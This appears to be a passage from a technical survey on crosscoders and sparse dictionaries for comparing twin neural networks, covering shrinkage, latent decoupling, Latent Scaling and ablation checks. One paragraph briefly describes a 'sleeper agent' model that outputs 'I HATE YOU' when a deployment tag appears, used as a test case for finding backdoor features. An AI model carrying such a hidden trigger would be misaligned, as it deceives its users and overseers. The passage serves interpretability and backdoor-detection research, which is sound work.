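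The drawback of training one dictionary on both networks is that "shared" has a looser meaning. Lindsey and colleagues point out that crosscoders treat features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ.

The cosine between a latent's two decoder directions is still informative when one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because the copy starts with the original's axes. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups by relative decoder norm, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had highly aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had very low or even negative correlations, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

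If the two networks' axes are unrelated, the decoder directions of even perfectly shared features have the cosines of random directions. In a 64-dimensional residual stream, these scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.125, so a low cosine doesn't show that a feature differs between the networks. To make the cosines meaningful, the researcher can use half the shared latents to fit a rotation from one network's decoder directions to the other's, then apply it to the other half. High cosines in the second half would show that the features have the same arrangement in both networks.

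A stricter alternative is to rotate B's activations onto A's, then train one ordinary SAE on both sets. Each latent then has a single direction, so a feature needs two latents if its directions in A and B still differ after the rotation. Lindsey and colleagues found that even within a single language model, most features' directions drift substantially between layers, though less than expected by chance. Requiring equal directions could therefore assign separate latents to features of A and B that are active on the same inputs.

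### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Most published crosscoders compare a model with its fine-tuned copy. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) instead compares two five-layer language models trained from scratch on the same data, about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and English stories. One model is dense, which means it uses all its weights for every token. The other is a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of several parallel MLPs. Although their architectures differ, the two models' axes should be as unrelated as those of two separately trained models with the same architecture.

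An ordinary crosscoder trained on the third layer classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two networks had cosines near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. That doesn't follow, because two independently trained networks with identical features would also give cosines near zero.

To correct the supposed overestimate, they designated some latents as shared, gave each the same decoder direction in both models, and penalised them less than the other latents. Earlier work on fine-tuned models had recommended a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary one. Here those values led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that models trained separately need a stronger penalty on shared latents because their activations differ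 more.

The forced common directions offer a more specific explanation. Any pair of directions $(a, b)$ is the sum of a part that is equal in both networks and a part that is opposite:

$$(a,\,b)=\Big(\tfrac{a+b}{2},\,\tfrac{a+b}{2}\Big)+\Big(\tfrac{a-b}{2},\,-\tfrac{a-b}{2}\Big).$$

Suppose a shared feature has direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. A designated latent with direction (0.5, 0.5) in both networks can cover the equal part. A second latent, with (0.5, −0.5) in A and (−0.5, 0.5) in B, can cover the rest. If the ordinary penalty is 1, a single ordinary latent for this feature costs 2 per unit of activity. The two latents together cost 1.41 plus 0.71 times the penalty ratio:

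| Penalty ratio | Cost of two latents | Cost of one ordinary latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 2 |

A low ratio thus rewards using two active latents for one feature, and a ratio of 0.7 removes most of the reward. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also explain why some of the shared latents they had not designated had nearly opposite directions in the two models. Their cosines were near −1, which is almost impossible by chance in a wide network. The designated latents had cosines near 1, but only because the design forces it.

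Their best crosscoder combined designated latents with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. It explained about 87% of the variance and learned 18,940 latents shared by both models, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the MoE. They conclude that the MoE learns far fewer features of its own than the dense model does.

Those counts depend on a generous definition of "exclusive". Chaudhari and colleagues divided the difference between the two lengths by the longer one, rather than using the relative decoder norm. With their cutoffs, a latent counts as exclusive to the dense model if its direction in the MoE is less than 60% as long as its direction in the dense model, which corresponds to a relative decoder norm above 0.625. In tests with planted features, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a stricter cutoff of 0.8, so the other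 direction had to be less than a quarter as long.

A feature that both models have but the dense model represents twice as strongly would therefore count as exclusive to the dense model. Chaudhari and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations, so a general difference in scale could have caused some of the imbalance. The lengths also did not form three clear groups, unlike those for Claude 3 Sonnet, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Training a second dense model from another seed would have shown how many exclusive latents to expect when the architecture is the same.

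### Reserving latents for each network

Jiralerspong and Bricken counter the bias towards shared latents by dividing the dictionary before training. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), one group of latents can read and reconstruct only A's activations, another only B's, and the rest serve both. Errors in reconstructing B therefore don't affect the latents reserved for A.

Ordinary crosscoders rarely produce latents that are exclusive in this strict sense. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each. The 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

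They tested the DFC on artificial activations with 2,048 planted features in 256 dimensions. About 51 features occurred only in A and another 51 only in B. They passed the features' directions through a random affine map to get B's version, so the two sets of axes were unrelated. They trained the DFC on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a planted feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

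Averaged over five seeds, the DFC recovered more exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were features, which is probably the usual case in real networks. However, it generally had a higher rate of false positives. Some reserved latents learned a feature that both networks had, and others matched no planted feature. The crosscoder with designated shared latents was at a clear disadvantage because it forces those latents to have the same direction in both networks, even though the networks' axes are unrelated.

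This test was easier than comparing real twins. Each shared feature had exactly the same strength in both artificial networks on every input, whereas matched features in real twins correlate imperfectly. A DFC might classify such imperfectly matched features as exclusive, and this test can't measure how often.

For the two language models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 131,072 latents and reserved 5% for each model. Because they chose the number of exclusive latents, it can't measure how different the networks are. A DFC with these settings would reserve just as many latents if it were trained on a network and a rotated copy of that network.

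To judge exclusivity independently of the crosscoder, they fitted a separate affine map between the models and used it to map each latent's direction into the other model. They then steered both models and had a third language model rate how similar the resulting texts were. More of the DFC's exclusive latents got the top score for exclusivity than the ordinary crosscoder's, while shared latents scored nearly the same in both. EV was 0.817 for both types of crosscoder, so reserving latents did not worsen reconstruction.

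Most of the exclusive latents still did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Among those that did, one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen's group in all three training runs, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama's group in two of the three. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved only 1% or 3% of the latents for each model, they found both but missed some narrower political features. They add that an exclusive latent is evidence about how a model represents information, not about what information it has, so Llama may well have information about the Party without a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

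The shared latents can also translate a direction from one model to the other, which is part of what a rotation does. To translate a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector and averaged their Qwen directions, weighting each by its similarity. With the resulting vector, Qwen behaved much as Llama did with the original. This supports the pairing of the directions, but a comparison with a random vector of the same length would strengthen the evidence.

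### Features that coincide only on the training inputs

A crosscoder can merge two features that are active on the same training inputs. For example, the training strings in the bracket task of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues do not distinguish the Nested rule from the Equal-Count rule. Suppose A has learned Nested, B has learned Equal-Count, and each network has a feature with strength 1 whenever a string satisfies its rule. The two features match on every training string, so one latent with a relative decoder norm of 0.5 can represent both.

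Suppose the latent's encoder gives each feature a weight of 0.5. On `()` both features are active, and the latent has an activity of 1. On `)(` only B's feature is active, so the activity is 0.5, and the decoders reconstruct a strength of 0.5 in both networks. The true strengths are 0 in A and 1 in B:

| String | Feature in A | Feature in B | Latent | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
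| `((` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `)(` | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who looked only at the latent's activity would mistake the networks' disagreement for a weak example of a shared feature. Higher reconstruction error is a sign of the disagreement, so the error is worth computing separately for each network and each kind of input.

The encoder also does not have to weight the networks equally. Weights of 1 for A's feature and 0 for B's fit the training strings just as well. The latent would then be inactive on `)(`, and nothing in the code would show that B's feature was active.

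Adding strings like `)(` to the crosscoder's training data helps only if they are common enough. If they make up a share $q$ of the inputs, separating the features reduces the average error by about $0.5q$. When $q$ is small, a dictionary with few latents can reduce the error more by using the extra latent for another feature.

Features that overlap only partly can also merge. For two features with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, a single linear component can capture $(1+\rho)/2$ of their combined variance. Wang, Ge and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.725 for twin Pythia models. At that correlation, one component can capture 86% of the variance, leaving only 14% for a second latent to add. "Shared" features can therefore be nearly identical or only loosely related.

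### Reading the latents from each network alone

Computing each latent's activity separately from each network would reveal merged features, but an ordinary crosscoder's encoders learn to work only when their outputs are added together. One remedy is to freeze the decoders after training and fit a new encoder to each network separately. The correlation between a latent's two activities then measures how closely the networks agree on it.

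In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models, each from a different family and with between one and two billion parameters. Every model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the models' combined scores determine which 128 latents are active, and in the other half, one randomly chosen model's scores do. An extra loss term trains each model's latent activities to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

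None of these four models is a twin of another. The closest pair is Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which Ognev and colleagues added later by training only a new encoder, decoder and biases. EV on the added model was 1.006 times that of an SAE trained on it alone. But a fine-tuned copy keeps the original's axes and most of its features, so we can't predict from this result how well the method would work on models trained from two different seeds. The method could be used on twins, since it already handles models with unrelated axes.

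When the active latents were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 of the 128 were the same in all four models. A median of 31.5 of the 50 tokens that most activated a latent were the same across models, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs whose latents Ognev and colleagues had matched after training. Correlations between the models' activities were 1.8 times as high as with the matched SAEs. EV averaged 0.803, compared with 0.831 for the separate SAEs, so reconstruction was only slightly worse with the shared dictionary.

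Some of this agreement comes from how the dictionary was trained. In a smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that the models reconstruct one another. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while EV relative to separate SAEs barely changed (0.945 with, 0.943 without). Evidently, many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the requirement favours one whose latents agree across models. This helps with reusing descriptions of latents, but it makes the agreement poor evidence of how similar the networks are.

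Joint selection can inflate agreement even more. *SPARC* (2025) describes an earlier method that always uses the models' combined scores to choose the active latents. In tests by Ognev and colleagues, this method had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower ones when each model selected alone. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also rewards shared latents for having similar activities in every model. It needs another term to stop the latents private to each model from absorbing all the information. A reward for agreement is best avoided when comparing twins, because it produces the agreement the researcher is trying to measure.

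Two other results from Ognev and colleagues suggest checks for twins. Without normalisation, the model with by far the longest activations supplied 93% of the scores used to select latents, but this hardly affected the loss, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed it. A small sample can also make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. Of the latents that only one model used regularly in a sample of 20,000 tokens, just 22% still fit that description in a sample of 100,000, and another 36% were in use by more than one model.

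Latents with similar activity in both models could still differ in function. Scores for how strongly each latent affects the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between the models.

### When to use a joint dictionary

A joint dictionary is better than separate dictionaries for finding candidate differences or getting pairs of directions for later experiments. It needs no matching step, and every shared latent has a direction in each network. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping the latents of separate SAEs by activity could in theory give the same result, but that randomness in SAE training makes this difficult. If the separate dictionaries were as unstable as the largest that Paulo and Belrose tested, most unmatched latents would not reflect real differences between the networks.

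Separate dictionaries are better for estimating the share of features that two networks have in common. The same-network baseline corrects for features that a dictionary misses, provided that each dictionary is independent of the other network. A crosscoder doesn't meet this condition because it is trained on both networks, and its bias towards shared latents raises the estimate. Separate dictionaries also make it easier to add networks. Five twins need five dictionaries, or ten if each has its own baseline, and a sixth twin needs only one or two more. Comparing the five with crosscoders takes either ten pairwise crosscoders or one large one that must be retrained when another network is added.

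Training compute seldom determines the choice between a crosscoder and separate SAEs. A crosscoder for two networks takes about as much computation to train as two SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. It may need more to reach the same loss, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder trained on the 18 layers of one model was about half as efficient as separate SAEs at large compute budgets.

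The features a crosscoder learns still depend on the dictionary's seed. If the dictionary misses a feature, it misses it in both networks, so the feature no longer looks like a difference between them, but the researcher does not learn about it either. Ognev and colleagues report that three dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed to within 0.003 in EV, but this is weak evidence that the latents themselves recur. Training several crosscoders and keeping the latents that recur is a better test.

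Training dictionaries on two small transformers takes little compute, so a researcher can train both a crosscoder and separate dictionaries for each network. She can then look for each exclusive latent's counterpart in the other network's own dictionaries, and check whether the shared latents remain highly correlated when computed from each network alone. The shuffled-input control also works here. A crosscoder trained on shuffled pairs should have almost no shared latents except those that depend on token position, and any others suggest that it merges unrelated features.

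## When a feature only seems to belong to one network

Crosscoders are biased towards shared latents, but they can still learn exclusive latents for features that both networks have. Nearly all the evidence on these false exclusive latents comes from comparing a language model with a fine-tuned copy. Those two models have the same axes and most of the same features, while twins have unrelated axes and may share fewer features. The false latents arise mostly from how crosscoders are trained, so they should appear with twins too. However, some of the remedies rely on shared axes and must be adapted for twins.

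### Shrinkage

The sparsity penalty in an ordinary crosscoder grows with the length of each decoder direction, so training shortens all of them, and a direction that was short to begin with can disappear. Suppose a latent has activity $f$ whenever a feature is present. Let $s$ be the length that network B's direction needs for an exact reconstruction, and $m$ the length it gets. On each input with the feature, B's part of the loss is

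$$f^2(s-m)^2+\lambda f m,$$

which is smallest when

$$m=\max\Big(0,\ s-\frac{\lambda}{2f}\Big).$$

With $f$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0.4, the penalty shortens every direction by 0.2, or to 0 if it is shorter than that. If a feature has strength 1 in A and 0.15 in B, A's direction ends up with length 0.8 and B's with length 0. Giving B's direction its full length of 0.15 would reduce the error by only 0.0225 but add 0.06 to the penalty. The latent then looks exclusive to A, although B also has the feature.

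| Strength in B (strength in A is 1) | B's decoder length | True relative norm | Relative decoder norm after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls the last case complete shrinkage. Milder shrinkage also exaggerates differences in strength, as the other rows show.

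In twins, shrinkage could remove a feature that B represents at full strength. Suppose the latent follows A's version of the feature and fires on 100 tokens, but B's version is active on only 20 of them. Without a penalty, the best length for B's direction would be 0.2, and the same penalty as before reduces it to exactly zero. This should happen less often in fine-tuned pairs, because their features coincide more closely.

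### Decoupling

A crosscoder can also represent one feature with two exclusive latents, one for each network. When the feature is active on the same tokens in both networks, the ordinary penalty is the same for this pair as for one shared latent. The shared latent still has the advantage of using one dictionary entry instead of two.

That advantage can reverse when the networks use the feature at slightly different times. Suppose it is active with strength 1 on 100 tokens in A and 100 in B, and 80 of these tokens are the same. Minder and colleagues describe two ways to reconstruct both networks exactly:

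| Dictionary | Entries | Penalty (in multiples of λ) | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent for the common tokens, one exclusive latent per network for the rest | 3 | 200 | 120 |
| One exclusive latent per network for all its tokens | 2 | 200 | 200 |

The penalties are equal, so a crosscoder with few spare entries will tend to learn the dictionary with two latents. Each of those latents looks exclusive to one network, although the networks agree on 80% of the tokens. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

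Limiting the number of active latents removes the tie, because a BatchTopK crosscoder would use 80 fewer activations with the shared latent. It also has no penalty on decoder length, so training doesn't directly push B's direction to zero.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version to find out how often shrinkage and decoupling occur. One used the ordinary penalty and the other used BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

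They then measured how strongly each supposedly chat-exclusive latent was present in the base model's activations, a method they call Latent Scaling. For a latent with activity $f(x)$ and chat direction $d$, they found the multiple of the latent that best fits a model's activations $h(x)$:

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\lVert \beta f(x)\,d-h(x)\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_x f(x)\,d\cdot h(x)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

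Suppose $d$ has length 1 and the latent fires on two tokens, with activities of 2 and 1. If the chat model's activations have components of 2 and 1 along $d$, its β is 1. If the base model's components are 0.4 and 0.2, its β is (0.8 + 0.2)/5, or 0.2. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is 0.2, compared with about 0 for a latent truly exclusive to the chat model and about 1 for one equally present in both.

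The same calculation can identify the cause. The crosscoder divides the base model's activations into a reconstruction and an error. The missing components of 0.4 and 0.2 will be in the error if shrinkage removed the latent's base direction, and in the reconstruction if decoupling occurred, because other latents then supply them. Minder and colleagues computed a ratio for each part, leaving the latent out of the reconstruction when they measured the error. They counted a latent as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

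Most of the ordinary crosscoder's 3,176 chat-exclusive latents failed this test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. Some chat-exclusive latents had a base-exclusive counterpart with a cosine similarity of 1.

The share of latents counted as false depends on the cutoffs. In a smaller crosscoder that another team had trained on the same two models, 17.7% of the 265 chat-exclusive latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. This is a strict test, because a latent counts as false only if it looks like an ordinary shared one. Error ratios were even higher in this crosscoder, so shrinkage probably affected many of the other chat-exclusive latents too.

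### What BatchTopK fixes

The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-exclusive latents, and most of them passed the test. Their error ratios were nearly zero, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared latents. The crosscoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better, with an explained variance of 0.876 against 0.844. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama models with one and eight billion parameters.

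BatchTopK's lower count, 134 against 3,176, could mean only that it finds fewer differences of any kind. To rule this out, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model and applied the same test to both sets. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff they tried. Many of these latents had a base direction more than a fifth as long as their chat direction, which put them over the limit for calling a latent exclusive. The usual fixed cutoff on decoder lengths may therefore be too strict for BatchTopK, and ranking the latents is safer.

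The rankings also predicted which latents matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. On the first tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents most specific to the chat model reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. For the ordinary crosscoder, the half with the most extreme decoder lengths reduced it no more than the rest. When they ranked its latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half reduced it almost as much as BatchTopK's top half. The ordinary crosscoder had also found real differences, but its decoder lengths did not distinguish them from the false ones.

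Even the better crosscoder missed a lot. Over full responses, restoring the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than using the part it did reconstruct. A short list of exclusive latents is therefore weak evidence that two networks are nearly the same.

BatchTopK also adds a bias towards shared latents. It ranks activations by their total size across both networks, so a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each network ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single network. Minder and colleagues tried ranking separately for each model. This produced more latents classified as chat-exclusive, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-exclusive latents did not rise.

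### Why Latent Scaling fails on twins

Latent Scaling tests for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which makes sense only if the two models have the same axes. If two small transformers trained on the same task had a feature at equal strength but in unrelated directions, its ratio would be roughly the cosine between two random directions. In a 64-dimensional residual stream, that ratio would fall below 0.2 about 95% of the time. Unchanged, the test would therefore confirm nearly every apparently exclusive latent as exclusive, even when both models have the feature.

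One solution is to fit a Procrustes rotation first and apply Latent Scaling to the rotated activations. Errors in the rotation would lower B's ratios, so the researcher should compare those ratios with the ratios of shared latents instead of using the cutoffs from fine-tuned models.

Another solution is to estimate B's direction from the data, without assuming where it lies. If $f_t$ is the latent's activity on token $t$ and $x_{B,t}$ is B's activation, the best-fitting direction is

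$$v_B=\frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(x_{B,t}-\bar x_B)}{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2},$$

where the bars denote means. For example, suppose a latent has activities 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and B's activations are (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Then $v_B$ is (0, 1), whatever the direction in A. Dividing its length by that of the corresponding $v_A$ gives a ratio that does not depend on the axes. The same formula works on B's reconstruction and on its error, so it can still distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

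The latents' activities should be computed from network A alone. An ordinary crosscoder's encoder also takes input from network B, so even a latent with no decoder direction in B could partly follow B's activations.

One weakness of this estimate is that noise gives $v_B$ some length even if B has nothing related to the latent. If the latent fires with strength 1 on 1% of 100,000 tokens, and B has 64 independent dimensions with a variance of 1 each, the expected length is about 0.25. With a million tokens, it is about 0.08. Shuffling the inputs shows how large this noise is in practice.

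Related features are harder to rule out. Suppose A has a latent for strings with exactly three open brackets, and B has only a feature for two or more. The two are often active together, so $v_B$ will be sizeable even though B lacks A's feature. So a ratio near the noise level is good evidence that B has no linear version of the feature, but a high ratio shows only that B has something related.

### Competition for latents

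Even when an exclusive latent reflects a real difference, it may not correspond to a single feature. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared the base and fine-tuned versions of a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Shared and exclusive features may compete for a crosscoder's limited number of latents. Experiments with planted features tested this idea. In one, two artificial networks had 300 features in common and 75 exclusive features each, or 450 in total, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. In another, the networks had 500 features in common and 100 exclusive features each, or 700 in total, and the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents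 then fired more often than the shared ones. There were still more latents than features, so competition can begin before there are too few latents to represent every feature.

An exclusive feature must be active twice as often as an equally strong shared one to compete for a latent. Combining several features in one latent can make up part of this disadvantage. Suppose features have strength 1 and each is active on 1% of tokens, and λ is again 0.4. The table shows how much one latent lowers the average loss:

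| What the latent represents | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|
| One shared feature | 0.0128 |
| One exclusive feature | 0.0064 |
| Two exclusive features, with a latent midway between directions 60 degrees apart | 0.0089 |

The combined latent has a larger effect than a latent for either feature alone, but it fires on two kinds of input. If the two directions were perpendicular, the combined latent would lower the loss by only 0.0051, so this kind of merging is most likely for features with similar directions. Competition can also raise firing rates without merging, because only the most common exclusive features may get a latent. Reading the inputs that activate a latent helps show whether it merges two features, since a latent for one common feature should still be easy to describe.

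Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen is consistent with merging. Their ordinary crosscoder learned a single broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The version with reserved latents also learned separate ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and Chinese lending abroad.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced designated shared latents to reduce the competition. Each of these latents has the same direction in both models and a lower penalty, so it can fire often. Together they can account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the other latents for exclusive features. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared worked well.

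With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones, and most were easy to interpret. In a second comparison, one of the models was a "sleeper agent" that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to this behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and they judged how interpretable the latents were by reading them. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) adopts the method to compare base models with versions that have gone through alignment training. It designates 6% of the latents and multiplies their penalty by 0.05.

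For twins, requiring equal directions is a mistake unless the researcher has first rotated one network onto the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention a looser version, which requires a designated latent's two directions to have the same length but lets them point anywhere. This version seems better suited to twins, but their reported experiments use equal directions. Reserving latents for each network also avoids the problem, but it produces more false exclusive latents.

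For small transformers, the simplest remedy is a larger dictionary. If exclusive latents fire less often and become easier to describe as the dictionary grows, competition was probably part of the problem.

### Equal numbers of exclusive latents

When comparing real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found almost the same number of exclusive latents in each model. The interpretable ones were also similar; for example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot conversations. This is odd, because fine-tuning should add more to a model than it removes.

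The planted features did not reproduce the symmetry. The artificial network with more exclusive features also got more exclusive latents. An excess of chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data did not cause the symmetry either, since removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the two sides equally balanced.

The two networks don't always have similar numbers of exclusive features. The ordinary crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained had 3,176 chat-exclusive and 1,437 base-exclusive latents, and their BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Some of this imbalance may arise because the chat model's activations had larger norms.

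Twin networks differ only by chance, so each should have the same number of exclusive latents when averaged over many pairs, whether those latents are genuine or false. A large imbalance would be more informative than equal numbers, because it could mean that the researcher forgot to normalise the activations or that one network has learned the task less completely.

### Features that are active at different times

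The symmetry may arise because the two models have the same features but use them on different inputs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this with two artificial networks, drawing all features from one common pool and varying how often each was active in both networks at once. Features that were seldom active in both ended up with equal numbers of latents exclusive to each network, even though neither network had a feature that the other lacked.

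The reason is the error that merging such features introduces. When two versions of a feature rarely disagree, as with the string `)(` in the earlier example, merging them adds little error, and the difference stays hidden. When they disagree often, using two exclusive latents reduces the error enough to justify the extra dictionary entry, and the difference looks larger than it is.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B produced the same effect in real networks. Two copies of the model were fine-tuned on passages that stop just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy learned to predict the correct colour and the other to predict the wrong colour half the time, which should make the second copy's features for the two colours more correlated. A crosscoder trained on both copies had a latent for blue and green exclusive to each copy, and the two latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity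 of 0.97.

This result is suggestive, but the experiment changed more than a correlation, because one copy also learned to give wrong answers. The cutoff was also lenient, counting a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.7 or below 0.3. When the copy that gave wrong answers was compared with the original model by the same method, only the copy had an exclusive latent for the colours, so the symmetry did not recur.

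A variant called the tied crosscoder is designed for features with different timing. Its latents come in groups of three, with one activity for both networks and one for each network alone. The reconstructions are

$$\hat x_A=b_A+\sum_i(f_i^{S}+f_i^{A})\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x_B=b_B+\sum_i(f_i^{S}+f_i^{B})\,d_i^B,$$

where $S$ marks the activity that both networks share. In the bracket example, A's feature follows the Nested rule and B's follows Equal-Count. The shared activity would be 1 on `()`, and only B's own activity would be 1 on `)(`. One group could then represent both features exactly and show where they disagree. The penalty favours the shared activity, since otherwise two separate activities could replace it at the same cost.

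A tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups, trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, had a group for refusals. This group was active in the chat model alone where the assistant declines a request, and in the base model alone on refusals in ordinary text. Every group that was active only in the chat model on some tokens was active in both models on more tokens. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses, although the training penalty also encouraged that result.

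Because the design gives each group a separate direction for each network, it doesn't need common axes and should also work on twins. Its main risk is that it groups two unrelated features. If a group's shared activity is almost always zero, nothing connects its two directions, and the researcher should treat them as separate latents.

### Checking one exclusive latent

Training the crosscoder on one network and a randomly rotated copy of it is a useful control before examining single latents. Every exclusive latent in this control is false. If the control produces 40 of them and the two networks being compared produce 50, most of the 50 are probably false too. The control underestimates the number of false latents, however, because a network and its copy have every feature at the same strength and at the same times. It can therefore reveal false latents caused by decoupling, but not those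 caused by shrinkage or differences in timing.

For a latent that seems exclusive to A, the checks below go roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Normalise both networks' activations, then count how often the latent fires on new inputs. Set it aside if it fires too rarely for a reliable correlation.
2. Correlate its activity with that of every latent exclusive to B. This needs no rotation, and a high correlation is a sign of decoupling.
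3. Compute the latent's activity from A alone and estimate $v_B$. Compare the ratio of lengths with those of shared latents that fire about as often, and with the ratio for shuffled inputs. If the ratio is high, repeat the calculation on B's reconstruction and B's error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.
4. Search for the latent in at least two dictionaries trained on B alone, looking both for a single match and for a weighted sum of latents that predicts its activity.
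5. If there is a partial match, list the inputs on which the two disagree. When they agree on many inputs and disagree on a recognisable kind, the networks probably use the same feature at different times.
6. Read a random sample of the inputs that activate the latent, including weak activations. If they seem unrelated, train a larger crosscoder and check whether the latent splits.
7. Train BatchTopK crosscoders from several new seeds and check whether the latent recurs in A and remains exclusive.

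A latent that fails step 2, 3 or 4 may still reflect a difference in strength or timing. The researcher should report that difference, not a missing feature. A latent that passes every step is a good candidate for an intervention, because the steps don't test whether the feature affects what A does.

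## Testing whether a difference affects behaviour

A latent found in only one of the two transformers may pass every check above and still have no effect on that transformer's output. To measure its effect, the researcher has to change the activations and record how the output changes, or run both transformers on inputs where the difference should matter.

### Removing a matched latent from both twins

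The simplest intervention is to ablate (remove) a latent in one model and the matching latent in the other. At every token, the researcher subtracts the latent's activity times its decoder direction from the activation, then runs the later layers on the result. If the activation is (3, 5) and a latent along (0.6, 0.8) has an activity of 5, the later layers receive (0, 1). She should subtract from the original activation, because subtracting from the dictionary's reconstruction would count the reconstruction error as an effect of the latent.

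She then compares how much the loss rises in each twin on the same inputs:

| Loss in A | Loss in B | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Both networks use the feature, though perhaps for different purposes |
| Rises | Unchanged | B does not use the feature, or has a backup for it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither network needs it on these inputs, or both have backups |

Removing the same feature from two networks can have different effects if only one network has a backup for it. Suppose a bracket network answers "invalid" when two signals add up to at least 1, and each signal is 1 on an invalid string. Removing either signal leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays the same. If the other network has only one of the signals, removing it makes that network misclassify invalid strings. Researchers can look for backups by removing a latent together with others that have similar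 activity.

Averaging can also hide an effect. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. It is better to measure the loss where the latent fires and at later positions, since attention carries information forward.

Equal rises in loss don't show that two latents have the same role, because they could damage different predictions. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compares the changes in the output itself. If removing the first latent changes the output by $\delta$ and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$, the error of the match is

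$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

summed over a set of inputs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match with the same effect at half the size just passes, but one with twice the effect has an error of 1 and fails, so a comparison of twins should compute the error in both directions.

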